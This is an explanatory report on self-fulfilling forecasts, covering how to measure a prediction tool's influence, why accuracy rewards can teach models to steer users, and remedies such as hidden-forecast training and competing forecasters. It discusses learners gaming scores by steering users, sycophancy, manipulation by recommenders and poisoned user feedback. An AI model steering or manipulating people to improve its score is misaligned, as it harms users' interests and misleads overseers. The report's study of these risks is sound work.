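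Wager and colleagues designed the method for companies whose many models feed into one another. Engineers in such a company may not know all the ways a prediction can affect later data, and switching off one model could break other software. Adding noise avoids both problems. But it measures the effect of changing a forecast slightly, not the effect of showing one at all.

Their pilot study used about 100,000 records from a classifier in a search engine. They added artificial feedback to half of the records, following half a dozen rules such as raising a feature's next value after a positive prediction. The noise was equivalent to about 2.5 percentage points for a prediction near 50 percent. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump where predictions changed from negative to positive. However, the researchers already expected that jump and gave the method its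 location.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes replacing the model's predictions with random ones while collecting data, then testing whether different predictions lead to different outcomes. The grocery app, for example, would tell similar households that they had a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of buying coffee, regardless of their past orders. This could show how outcomes change across the full range of predictions, including sudden jumps that adding a little noise to the predictions would miss. The experiments that secretly raised or lowered predicted star ratings worked similarly.

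Random predictions are more troubling when they have serious consequences. A false coffee forecast might lead a household to buy a jar it didn't need, but a random credit score could leave a borrower with an interest rate they can't afford. Even with coffee, showing random predictions would mean giving people information known to be false, which hiding the forecast avoids.

### Treating old forecasts as data

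A company that has never run a trial may still have records of its past forecasts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study what it can learn from them. They train a second model to predict the outcome y from both the person's features x and the forecast ŷ that the first model issued. The goal is to estimate

M(x, ŷ) = E[y | x, do(ŷ)]

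This is the average outcome for people with features x if the company showed them the forecast ŷ, which gives a response function for each type of person. If the second model estimates this function accurately, the company can enter a planned model's forecasts and see how people would respond before launching it.

This fails if the first model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same forecast for the same features. Suppose an app's forecast for oat milk is the share of a household's past orders that contained it. Households with a share of 40 percent see "40 percent" and buy oat milk in 44 percent of their next orders. The forecast might be influencing them with a strength of 0.6, or it might have no effect and households with that history might buy oat milk 44 percent of the time anyway. More records would not show which explanation is right, because every household with a share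 of 40 percent saw the same forecast.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues reproduced this failure in simulations based on US census data. The second model attributed the outcomes entirely to the forecasts. When the researchers replaced the first model with a very different one, the second model predicted worse than a model that had never used the forecasts.

They prove that the method can work under any one of three conditions, each with its own assumptions. One is randomness in the forecasts, which lets the second model compare similar households that saw different numbers. Some companies already add random noise to protect privacy. A little noise was enough in the simulations, but these used 200,000 records.

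Another condition is that the first model is more complicated than the behaviour it predicts, which the paper calls overparameterisation. Suppose purchases would naturally rise in a straight line with some feature x, but the forecasts also contain a curved term, 0.4x². If purchases then contain a curved term of 0.24x², it must come from the forecasts, and their influence is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. The weakness is that the company can't check from the same records whether purchases would naturally follow a straight line. If they already followed a curve without the forecasts, the method would wrongly count that curve as influence.

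The condition that best suits a shopping list is that forecasts come in distinct categories, such as "listed" and "not listed". Suppose the app lists coffee whenever its predicted chance of being bought is at least 50 percent. Households at 49 and 51 percent should be nearly identical, except that only those at 51 percent see coffee on the list, so a sudden jump in purchases at 50 percent is the effect of listing it. This method, which economists call regression discontinuity, requires nothing beyond keeping the records, but it measures influence only on purchases near the cutoff. Extending the result to milk would mean assuming that listing raises the chance of every purchase by the same amount, which can't be true of items the household nearly always buys.

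Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also calculate the cost of ignoring influence. Suppose a forecast adds α times its value to the outcome. A company trains a model on behaviour under an old forecaster f, without recording what f predicted, and then introduces a new forecaster g. With squared error, the trained model's extra error is

α² × the average of (f(x) − g(x))²

For other losses with suitable curvature, the paper proves upper and lower bounds of the same form. If α is 0.6 and the two forecasters differ by 20 percentage points for every household, the trained model's forecast is 12 percentage points away from the new chance of a purchase. That adds 0.12² = 0.0144 to its expected Brier score. If the influence were half as strong, the increase would be a quarter as large, 0.0036.

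The error also grows with the distance between the old and new forecasts, so the researchers recommend making small changes and collecting new data along the way. They also urge companies to record their forecasts, because few public datasets include them and no one can reconstruct a forecast's effect without a record of it.

The approach assumes that forecasts change outcomes but not people's features, which is a particular problem for shopping apps. In a grocery app, the main features are earlier orders, which earlier lists helped shape. The approach may still measure how this Friday's list affected this Friday's order, but it will treat a habit that the lists created as if it had always been there.

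### Watching for drift

The least informative methods look for signs that a model is changing its own data but don't measure the size of the change. Many companies already monitor changes in their data over time, which engineers call "concept drift". Drift caused by the model is hard to distinguish from drift with other causes, such as a new season or a competitor's price cut.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called CheckerBoard. It divides the range of one feature into bands and gives every case in a band the same prediction, whatever the model would have predicted. After a set period, the bands swap predictions. If a type of case keeps becoming more common while it receives a certain prediction, the method attributes the increase to the predictions.

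In simulations with 100,000 cases each, CheckerBoard usually detected strong influence, and longer periods between swaps made weaker influence easier to detect. It also worked well under most drift from other causes. But it raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs where the predictions had no influence, although the threshold for the statistical test was 1 percent.

DDM, an ordinary drift detector that raises an alarm when a model's error increases, failed to detect the influence in every simulation. The feedback was self-fulfilling, so it could reduce the error instead. Another detector, ADWIN, monitors the data themselves. It detected most of the changes the model caused, but it couldn't identify the cause. A company that monitors only its forecasting app's accuracy will therefore get no warning when the app starts to make its own forecasts come true.

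CheckerBoard also has to run before the model and its users settle into a stable pattern, because after that there is no drift to detect. Once the oat-milk forecast has settled at 50 percent, for example, CheckerBoard can't detect the app's influence, even though the app has raised purchases by 20 points. A trial with held-out households could still find the difference.

CheckerBoard also requires the company to make some predictions it expects to be wrong, so it has the same main drawback as random forecasts and provides less information. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known influence, so they tested the method by adding artificial influence to three existing datasets. It failed on the one in which only 0.172 percent of cases belonged to the rarer class. Shopping data is similarly imbalanced, because a household buys only a tiny fraction of a shop's products on any trip.

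### Measuring influence from outside the company

All these methods need access to the app or its records, and a company may not want to publish what it finds. Regulators and researchers therefore need a measure that they can estimate themselves. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define one. Performative power is how far a platform can move its users' behaviour by changing what its algorithm shows. For N users, it is

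PP = max over a of (1/N) Σ E|z₀(u) − z_a(u)|

Here z₀(u) is what user u does under the present algorithm, and z_a(u) is what the same user would do if the platform took action a instead. For each action, the formula averages the size of the change over all users, then takes the largest average. The investigator chooses the set of actions and the behaviour to measure.

For the Friday list, each listed item is a unit, and hiding the list is the only action considered. In the earlier breakdown, showing the list changed eight of the 20 decisions, or 0.40, although the uplift was only 0.30. A trial measures the uplift but not the share of decisions changed, so it gives a minimum for performative power. Including other actions, such as filling the cart in advance, could only raise performative power.

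Hardt and colleagues intended performative power as a measure for competition law, where investigators often struggle to define the market a digital platform belongs to. To use it, investigators don't need to define the market or know what the platform is trying to achieve. In the paper's theoretical model, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most performative power, and competition reduces that power.

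In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied the idea to Google and Bing. They built a Chrome extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers used for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random and then displayed the results. It might leave the results alone, swap two of the top three, or remove advertisements and shopping boxes, but it never added anything. Repeating a search brought back the same arrangement, so that participants wouldn't notice the results moving.

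The volunteers made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google. The researchers kept 45,625 of these, discarding clicks where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results and clicks from each person's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. Google's top result normally received 43 percent of clicks, but only 24 percent when the extension moved it down one place. It lost more than half of its clicks when moved down two places. In searches where Google would show a shopping box, the top result received 66 percent fewer clicks when it was second, below advertisements and boxes, than when it was first without them.

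The experiment also separates some of Google's accuracy from its influence. Whichever result came first received the most clicks, even when the extension had put it there. Any of these orders could therefore look right if judged only by clicks. But the result Google ranked first received more clicks in the top position than the results it ranked second or third did when the extension moved them there. So the ranking reflected what people wanted as well as affecting what they clicked.

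These figures measure only immediate effects, because the extension chose a new arrangement for each search. The analysis assumes that one altered page doesn't change how someone behaves on the next search, which is plausible because the changes were small. During the European Commission's investigation of Google's shopping service, an experiment on Bing with larger changes had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. The researchers had contacted the Powermeter volunteers personally, so the volunteers may not represent search users in general.

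A more recent audit, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), randomly assigned people instead of searches. It recruited 1,065 Americans for two weeks and used a Chrome extension to study the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's results. One group saw Google as usual, while the extension removed the summaries for another. For searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search when they saw it and 0.61 when they didn't, a reduction of 38 percent. In a later abstract, Agarwal (2026) puts the reduction at 39.8 percent.

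This result is more convincing because the groups clicked equally often on searches that didn't trigger a summary, and because participants generally didn't notice what the extension was doing. People without summaries were also just as satisfied with their searches. The extension sent a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many people in that group left, and many tried to get around the redirection with other extensions, so Agarwal and Sen treat the group's results as exploratory.

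The technique used on search results and summaries would also work on a supermarket website that predicts a household's shopping. The extension could record each predicted list, hide it from some households and check what all the households ordered. Researchers could then calculate both hit rates without the company's help. They couldn't do this in a phone app, because a Chrome extension can't access it. They would also struggle to find households that had never seen the list, because only the company can easily withhold it from the day a household joins.

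### What an honest accuracy report would contain

Most accuracy reports give a single hit rate. With the numbers from the 10,000 trips and the held-out households, a more informative one for the Friday app might look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hit rate, forecast hidden | 45% ± 3 |
| Hit rate, forecast shown | 75% ± 1 |
| Uplift | 30 points ± 3 |
| Previous exposure | six months of weekly lists |
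| Hit rate in households that had never seen a list | 35% ± 7 |

The margins in the first three rows are calculated as if trips were independent, so they would need to be wider in a real report to allow for repeated trips. The margin in the last row already allows for them, and it is the widest because it is based on only 20 households.

A company should publish its hit rates alongside how long users had been reading the forecasts when it tested them. In a household's first week, a hidden hit rate of 45 percent reflects habits that the list has barely affected. After three years, the same rate may reflect many habits that began with the list. A company can't tell how many without a held-out group, but it can still report the length of exposure.

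## Does rewarding accuracy teach a tool to steer its users?

Rewarding accuracy can teach a tool to steer its users, but only if the training method gives the tool credit for changing their behaviour. Fitting a model to orders that households have already placed doesn't do this, because past orders can't respond to a new forecast. Trying different forecasts on real users and keeping whichever scores best does, even if nobody at the company intends to steer them. Researchers have shown both results in small experiments and simulations, but there is little evidence from real products.

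### The best-scoring forecast

In the oat-milk example, where R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, retraining moved the forecast from 30 percent to 50, and the household's purchases rose with it. This influence was accidental and worsened the app's expected Brier score. The only honest forecast, meaning the only one that matches what happens after the household sees it, is 50 percent, which scores 0.25. A tool that found the best possible score would display 0 or 100 percent, which are neither honest nor neutral forecasts but get a lower, and so better, score of 0.20.

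Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out the best-scoring forecast for any yes-or-no outcome whose probability changes linearly with the forecast. If the slope α is 0.5 or more, as it is for oat milk, the best-scoring forecast is always 0 or 100 percent. If α is positive but below 0.5, the best-scoring forecast exaggerates the honest one, lying (1 − α)/(1 − 2α) times as far from 50 percent until it reaches 0 or 100.

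If the honest forecast for coffee is 60 percent, the best-scoring forecast is 65 percent with a slope of 0.25 and 80 percent with a slope of 0.4. After the 80 percent forecast, the household buys coffee only 68 percent of the time. Exaggerating improves the score only slightly, from 0.240 for the honest forecast to 0.239 for the 65 percent forecast and 0.232 for the 80 percent forecast (lower is better).

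Self-negating forecasts have the opposite distortion. Suppose the honest forecast is a 68 percent chance that road A will be quieter than road B, and each extra point on the forecast lowers that chance by a quarter of a point. The best-scoring forecast is 65 percent, because a lower number sends fewer drivers to road A and makes the outcome slightly more predictable. Tsoy and colleagues also find that, in such cases, a forecaster that ignores its own influence shifts behaviour further than one that optimises for it.

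Exaggeration can even help people. In one of the paper's examples, a drug company overstates how well its drug works, and the placebo effect then cures more patients. But patients and doctors may find it harder to tell which drug is best.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example with a much worse result. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. No forecast is correct for these patients, but a forecast of exactly 70 percent gets the best expected score. Since 70 percent is not above the cutoff, they get no extra care and 90 percent of them die. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast high enough to get them the care.

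### Would a different score help?

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that when a forecast can't affect the outcome, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that no such rule guarantees that honest reporting scores best once forecasts influence outcomes. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent, they construct a way people could respond that makes that forecast the only honest one, yet some other forecast scores better. They also prove that if responses vary randomly and smoothly enough, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent.

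Calculus shows why, at least for the Brier score. At an honest forecast, the squared error is zero, and a tiny change in the forecast barely increases it. But the same change also makes the household slightly easier or harder to predict. The expected score changes at the rate

R′(p)(1 − 2p)

where R′(p) is the slope of the response. This rate is zero only if the household ignores small changes in the forecast or if p is exactly 0.5. In every other case, a small departure from honesty improves the score. Oat milk is one of the exceptions, because its honest forecast is 0.5. But its slope is above 0.5, so the honest forecast is where the score is worst.

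When forecasts have little influence on the outcome, the best-scoring one is close to the true chance. For yes-or-no outcomes and the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that its error is at most its distance from 50 percent multiplied by the steepest slope of the response, which is the most the true chance shifts per point of change in the forecast. With a slope of 0.2, the error is at most 10 percentage points. In their simulations, the worst errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5, where the limit is 25 points.

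A forecaster that gave only honest forecasts could still have a reason to steer if it had several to choose from. In another of the paper's examples, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once published. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 at 60 percent but 0.09 at both 10 and 90. The forecaster therefore does better by making a run either very unlikely or very likely, and scores equally well either way.

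Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided that the outcome is yes-or-no and there is a known limit on how sharply people's response can change with the forecast. But these rules penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. The researchers compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. A model trained this way might learn to forecast well when the probability is near two-thirds and badly when it is near one-half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that no rule can give the guarantee for three or more outcomes, such as which of three brands of coffee a household will buy.

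### When would a learner find the incentive?

An incentive in the score matters only if the training method responds to it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, explains why the most common method, gradient descent, doesn't. Gradient descent holds the recorded outcome fixed, calculates how the loss would change if the forecast were slightly different, and adjusts the model to reduce that loss.

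Suppose the oat-milk app shows 30 percent, so the household buys with a chance of 38 percent. With the orders held fixed, the average slope of the loss is

2(p − R(p)) = 2(0.30 − 0.38) = −0.16

The slope is negative, so raising the forecast lowers the loss, and training moves the forecast up towards 50 percent. If the calculation also included the household's response, it would have a second term:

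R′(p)(1 − 2p) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The total slope would then be +0.08, and training would move the forecast down towards 0. The two methods therefore move the forecast in opposite directions for the same household and the same score.

Programmers call a deliberate block on the second term a "stop-gradient". A company that trains on old orders doesn't need to add one, because no household can respond to the forecasts made during training. Even repeated retraining never favours a forecast for making the household predictable, as long as each round only fits the latest orders.

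Reinforcement learning can remove the protection, because it learns from the scores of forecasts it has tried. Suppose the app shows random probabilities for a while and records the average Brier score for each. If it then uses whichever display scored best, it will show 0 or 100 percent. It has learned to steer the household without a model of how the household responds. Tsoy and colleagues found the same effect in simulations, where a reinforcement learning algorithm that started with no information about users' responses explored for a while, then settled close to the biased forecasts that their formulas predicted.

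A company can also do this by hand if it chooses between versions of its app based on live accuracy. Suppose version A displays "50 percent" for oat milk and version B displays "100 percent". Version B would do much worse on old orders, but its live score averages 0.20 against version A's 0.25. After about 250 orders, the gap would be roughly twice the standard error of version B's average. A manager who saw these results would probably choose version B as the more accurate one.

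Tuning the training process can have the same effect. A company might test how often to retrain the model, or how much each round may change it, and choose the settings with the best live scores over several months. Treutlein and Hudson point out that such a search favours learning methods that exploit their influence, even if each round of training ignores that influence.

The incentive to steer also depends on whether the objective counts future scores. Tsoy and colleagues consider a tool that updates so quickly that people respond to its previous forecast instead of its current one. If only the current score counts, the best forecast is honest, because today's forecast can't affect today's outcome. If the next score counts too, the tool can raise its total score by giving a less accurate forecast now. Suppose the chance of buying coffee is 60 percent and would stay there without any influence,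 each extra point in the forecast raises the next chance by 0.6 points, and the second score counts for 90 percent as much as the first. The best first forecast is then 68 percent, which is wrong by 8 points but raises the chance of a purchase next time to about 65 percent. The tool then forecasts that chance honestly.

### The first tests

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the first experiments on which learning methods find incentives to cause such a shift, which is a change in the data a system receives caused by its own outputs. The researchers say that an incentive is present if causing the shift would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn to cause it even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the learning method can reveal a hidden incentive without any change to the score.

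Their simplest test is a prediction task with two targets, y₁ and y₂. Both are random numbers with an average of 0, so the best honest forecast for each is 0. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next y₁ will be 0 instead of random. If y₁ normally has a variance of 1, forecasting just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on y₂ and removes 1 from the error on y₁. The learner passes if it keeps forecasting 0.

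Ordinary gradient training passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the combined method often failed the test. Gradient training still pulled each copy's forecast towards 0, but copies that happened to forecast above 0.5 for y₂ had lower errors afterwards, so they were less likely to be replaced. Larger populations and more frequent replacement both led to more failures.

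In a second test, the learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own past self. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to count only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Learners trained with a standard policy-gradient method and no outer selection process did so, but adding population-based training, which is such a process, often led learners to cooperate.

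Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, sometimes failed this test without any outer selection process. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which gives a reward of 0, with defecting after defecting, which gives −0.5. This made cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. A shopping app could go wrong in a similar way if it compared forecasts that it had been showing to different households for months, because the better scores might come from habits that the earlier forecasts had created.

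Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which type of article each user will click on. In the simulation, seeing a topic at the top of the page always increases a user's interest in it. Users become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. The recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by changing people's interests or by driving away people who are hard to predict. A grocery app's hit rate could also rise if households with irregular shopping stopped using it.

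Population-based training with 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests faster and by more overall, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. To check whether better forecasting alone explained the larger change, the researchers compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those from population-based training had caused more change when accuracy was above 60 percent, but less when it was low.

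The researchers built the drift into this simulation, so it can't show how much real recommenders change people. But it shows that two training methods that use the same measure of accuracy can produce different amounts of influence. A company that reports only what it optimises for, such as predicted clicks, therefore leaves out important information about how it chooses which models to keep.

### Systems that learn from user feedback

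There is still little direct evidence that real products learn to steer users this way. Language models are an obvious place to look because they can influence people far more flexibly than a shopping list can and because companies train them on users' reactions. *Hidden Incentives* had already noted that a system trained on human feedback could improve its results by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

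*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) confirms part of the loop, that users' ratings can change what a model tells people. It notes that companies repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and it shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information. A model would learn to steer users only if it also changed them and training rewarded it for the ratings they then gave.

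The paper also cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a failure of training on feedback, but a sycophantic model can get good ratings just by matching what users already like. It would be steering users only if the flattery made them easier to please and training rewarded the model for that change.

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) comes closer, because it optimises language models to win audiences' approval. It warns that model outputs could increasingly shape people's preferences. However, its audiences were simulated, and the paper leaves open whether human feedback would have the same effects, since real people can check facts and penalise a model for inventing them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a personalised model might gradually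 shift its users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. It presents this as a risk, not an experimental finding.

Companies could test for steering more directly. A grocery company could train one version of its app only on old orders and select another for its accuracy with live users, then show each to a random group of new households for six months. It could also have both versions make hidden forecasts for households that had never seen a list. If the second version was more accurate than the first only when households saw its forecasts, the improvement probably came from influence. The company would also need to count the households that left each group, because losing unpredictable customers would improve accuracy too.

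### Very capable predictors

Some researchers worry that a sufficiently capable predictor might steer people even if training never rewarded it for this. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story in Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), made the worry popular. In the story, the makers of a powerful forecasting machine want only accuracy, and the characters disagree about what the machine will do. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises the problems they raise. The machine's forecasts of share prices and elections might come true because people act on them. The machine might also push the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict, however unpleasant, or develop goals of its own.

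That article gives real examples of the push towards predictability. States introduced permanent surnames, which made people easier to identify, tax and conscript. The psychologist Philip Tetlock advises forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to pay off, so good forecasters learn to avoid the most intractable ones. These cases show that people and institutions sometimes make their own predictions easier, but not that a machine trained to predict would do the same.

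The most careful version of the argument is in Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein's *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, which discusses "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Suppose a company trains an oracle entirely on past events that its answers couldn't have affected. At least three rules would then fit the training data equally well:

- Forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.
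- Forecast what will happen once people have seen it.
- Give whichever forecast will get the best score.

The rules differ only when people can react to the forecast, and the training data contain no such cases. For oat milk, the rules would give forecasts of 30 percent, 50 percent, and either 0 or 100 percent. The data contain no cases that separate the rules, so they don't determine which one the oracle will follow after launch.

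Careful credit assignment can keep training from rewarding a forecast for fulfilling itself. If nobody sees a forecast before its outcome is known, the forecast can't have caused the outcome. This common reply is a good reason not to expect ordinary forecasting models to learn steering by accident, but it doesn't show which of the three rules a very capable model would follow in a situation that training didn't cover. Some people worry that such a model could work out for itself that some forecasts are self-fulfilling. Others find the idea far-fetched and think that AI systems designed to act on their own are a more serious danger.

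Part of the disagreement is about whether a predictor would identify itself in its own model of the world. On one view, it has no special access to facts about itself, just as having a brain doesn't teach people how brains work. It could then predict the effects of "the forecasting machine" without connecting that machine to the answer it was about to give. On the other view, a predictor that has to represent its own behaviour could do so more simply by reusing its existing prediction mechanism than by storing a second copy, and that reuse would create the connection.

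Hudson and Treutlein themselves give a reason to expect honesty. Choosing the best-scoring forecast takes more calculation than reporting an estimated probability, and the extra work brings no benefit during training, so training may favour simply reporting the estimate. They also think that oracles will probably be "myopic", meaning that they won't use one forecast to improve the score of another. One commenter on the post thought this was obviously the default. Hudson replied that it was more likely than not, but that training doesn't push towards it and nobody can yet guarantee or test for it.

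This debate matters little for the shopping tools described so far, because a model like Picnic's CARP cannot represent a reader who might react. The more realistic risk is that the company chooses between models by their live scores. The debate matters more for language models, which can reason about their readers. So far it rests more on arguments than on experiments.

### Training only on hidden forecasts

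The most direct remedy is to hide a random share of forecasts and train only on the hidden ones. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes how a company would use this approach to train a "counterfactual oracle", which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A forecast that nobody sees can't change its outcome, so steering can't improve the training score, whichever learning method the company uses.

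An app that hides one forecast in ten and trains only on the hidden ones learns from just a tenth of its orders. Its forecasts will also be wrong when it shows them. The oat-milk app would learn the hidden rate of 30 percent and display it, the household would then buy oat milk 38 percent of the time, and training would never correct the 8-point gap. The display would be misleading unless it was labelled as a forecast of what the household would do without the app. This kind of training also doesn't remove accidental influence, since the display still raises purchases from 30 percent to 38.

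Information can also leak. People who don't get an answer may rephrase the question, and if the system answers this time, its answer can affect the outcome of the hidden forecast. On a shopping app, lists that users saw earlier can also affect the outcome by creating habits.

Several forecasters can also undo each other's precautions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each have an oracle that predicts semiconductor prices as if nobody will see its own answer. Each oracle still has to account for the other's published forecast, so the two can still reach a self-fulfilling forecast. The same could happen with two shopping apps that forecast whether a household will buy oat milk. When one app hides its forecast, the household still sees the other's. If each app retrains on the shopping trips for which it hid its own forecast, both forecasts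 will climb to 50 percent, just as they would with ordinary retraining.

### Moving models between groups of users

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each copy of a model to a different environment after every step. If a copy makes one group of users more predictable, the next copy to serve that group benefits, so the first copy gains no selection advantage from steering them.

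In the two small tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection. When there were ten learners and selection happened after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time in the game against their past selves. Context swapping did not work in the simulated news recommender, which was the test most like a real product.

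A grocery company could try something similar by rotating competing versions of its app among households each week. That would stop a version from benefiting from a habit it had created the week before. But it wouldn't help with oat milk, because the display changes the same order the company uses to score it. Version B, which displays "100 percent", would still score 0.20 in whichever household it served.

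### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's joint scoring rules score each of two or more forecasters by how much better it does than the others. If one forecaster makes the world more predictable, its rivals' forecasts become more accurate too, so it gains no advantage. The method also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen under each action people might take in response.

The hospital example shows why a single forecaster isn't enough. Suppose the hospital asks for the chance of death with and without extra care, then chooses the option with the lower risk. An honest forecaster gives 20 percent with care and 90 percent without. The hospital provides the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16. A dishonest forecaster could give 95 percent with care and 90 percent without. The hospital would then withhold the care, so the false forecast would never be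 tested, and the forecaster would get a better expected score of 0.09.

Now suppose the hospital has two forecasters and acts on the most favourable forecast from either. If one lies about the care and the other is honest, the hospital provides the care. The liar's expected score is 0.72 and the honest forecaster's is 0.16, so the liar loses by 0.56. If both lie in the same way, they tie, and either could win by telling the truth. Hudson proves that honest forecasting is always an equilibrium under this method, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition can achieve such honesty.

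Hudson also tested the method in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately let models earn reward by influencing which action the user chose. Without competition, the models became more accurate about whichever action the user took but less accurate across all the actions, and the user's results stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition could also reduce steering in models that had already learned it. When two slightly different forecasts from the same model competed, steering fell faster and further than when Hudson removed the reward for influence.

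The theory assumes that all the forecasters have the same information, and Hudson has tested the method only in the small simulated world. The method also needs a detailed enough list of possible actions. In one of Hudson's examples, a diner asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about the dishes. A forecaster could then influence which dish the diner orders, for example by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal, so that they choose something cheap. Similarly, competing models in a shopping app could forecast purchases with an item listed and not listed, but if the app also displays a probability, the household may respond to the number itself, so each possible number would count as a separate action.

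A simpler form of competition shows users the average of many independent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if each forecaster has little weight in a prediction market, the market's forecast will be close to honest. With 100 equally weighted models for oat milk, one model could change the household's response by only 0.006 points for each point it added to its own forecast. By the limit given earlier, its best-scoring forecast would be wrong by at most 0.3 points. Averaging works only if the company scores each model separately. If it chose whole groups of models by the live accuracy of their average, the incentive to steer would return.

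### Ignoring gains from changing the user

A company can also choose an objective that gives no credit for changes in behaviour. The stop-gradient does this by treating the outcome as fixed while training adjusts the forecast. Methods that minimise regret do the same if they compare each forecast with the best alternative for the outcomes that occurred, not the outcomes the alternative would have caused. Treutlein and Hudson show that any forecasts such methods settle on are honest.

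This protects users from deliberate optimisation but not from influence. It is how the oat-milk forecast reached 50 percent. When there are several honest forecasts, as in the wine example, the starting point still determines which one the app reaches. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than letting the score determine the forecast, but they would prefer forecasts about things the forecaster can't affect.

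The protection also has to cover every choice the company makes. If engineers train ten models with stop-gradients and launch whichever has the best live Brier score, they restore the incentive the stop-gradients removed. To avoid this, they could compare the models on hidden forecasts and use live results only to check whether households find the list useful.

Removing a tool's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer the first, because people's preferences can change for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. An app that lost points whenever a household's shopping changed might discourage a family from giving up meat or learning to cook. An app that ignored such changes when scoring its forecasts would have no incentive to encourage or prevent them.

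## When does a self-fulfilling forecast manipulate its user?

A forecast that comes true because the user saw it hasn't necessarily manipulated them. On most accounts, it manipulates the user only if it influences them in a way they can't easily see and exploits a weakness in how they make decisions. A shopping list does this if it passes off the shop's most profitable products as the household's usual order, but not if it reminds the household about washing powder. Most disagreement is about the cases in between, especially apps that have learned to steer their users without anyone at the company intending it.

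### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, both happen in the open. Manipulation leaves the person's options unchanged. It may involve a lie or rely on a bias, such as the tendency to leave a default unchanged.

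This definition covers some nudges and not others. Susser and colleagues think a nutrition label is fine, because it helps people notice and weigh information. They call placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria "plausibly manipulative", because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice. They add that such a nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

They also argue that manipulation's deepest harm is to people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. For example, a household tricked into buying one packet of biscuits may still control its shopping.

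Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are more concerned with systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They don't settle on a definition, but discuss four features that one could include:

- Incentive: influencing the user would improve the system's reward or loss during training.
- Intent: the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its influence serves an objective.
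- Covertness: the user is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the user would have been better off without the influence.

A system can have "intent" in this sense without having a mind. One test that Carroll and colleagues discuss is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose listing coffee stopped making households more likely to buy it. An app that listed coffee because of that effect would stop listing it, while an app that listed coffee because of past orders would continue.

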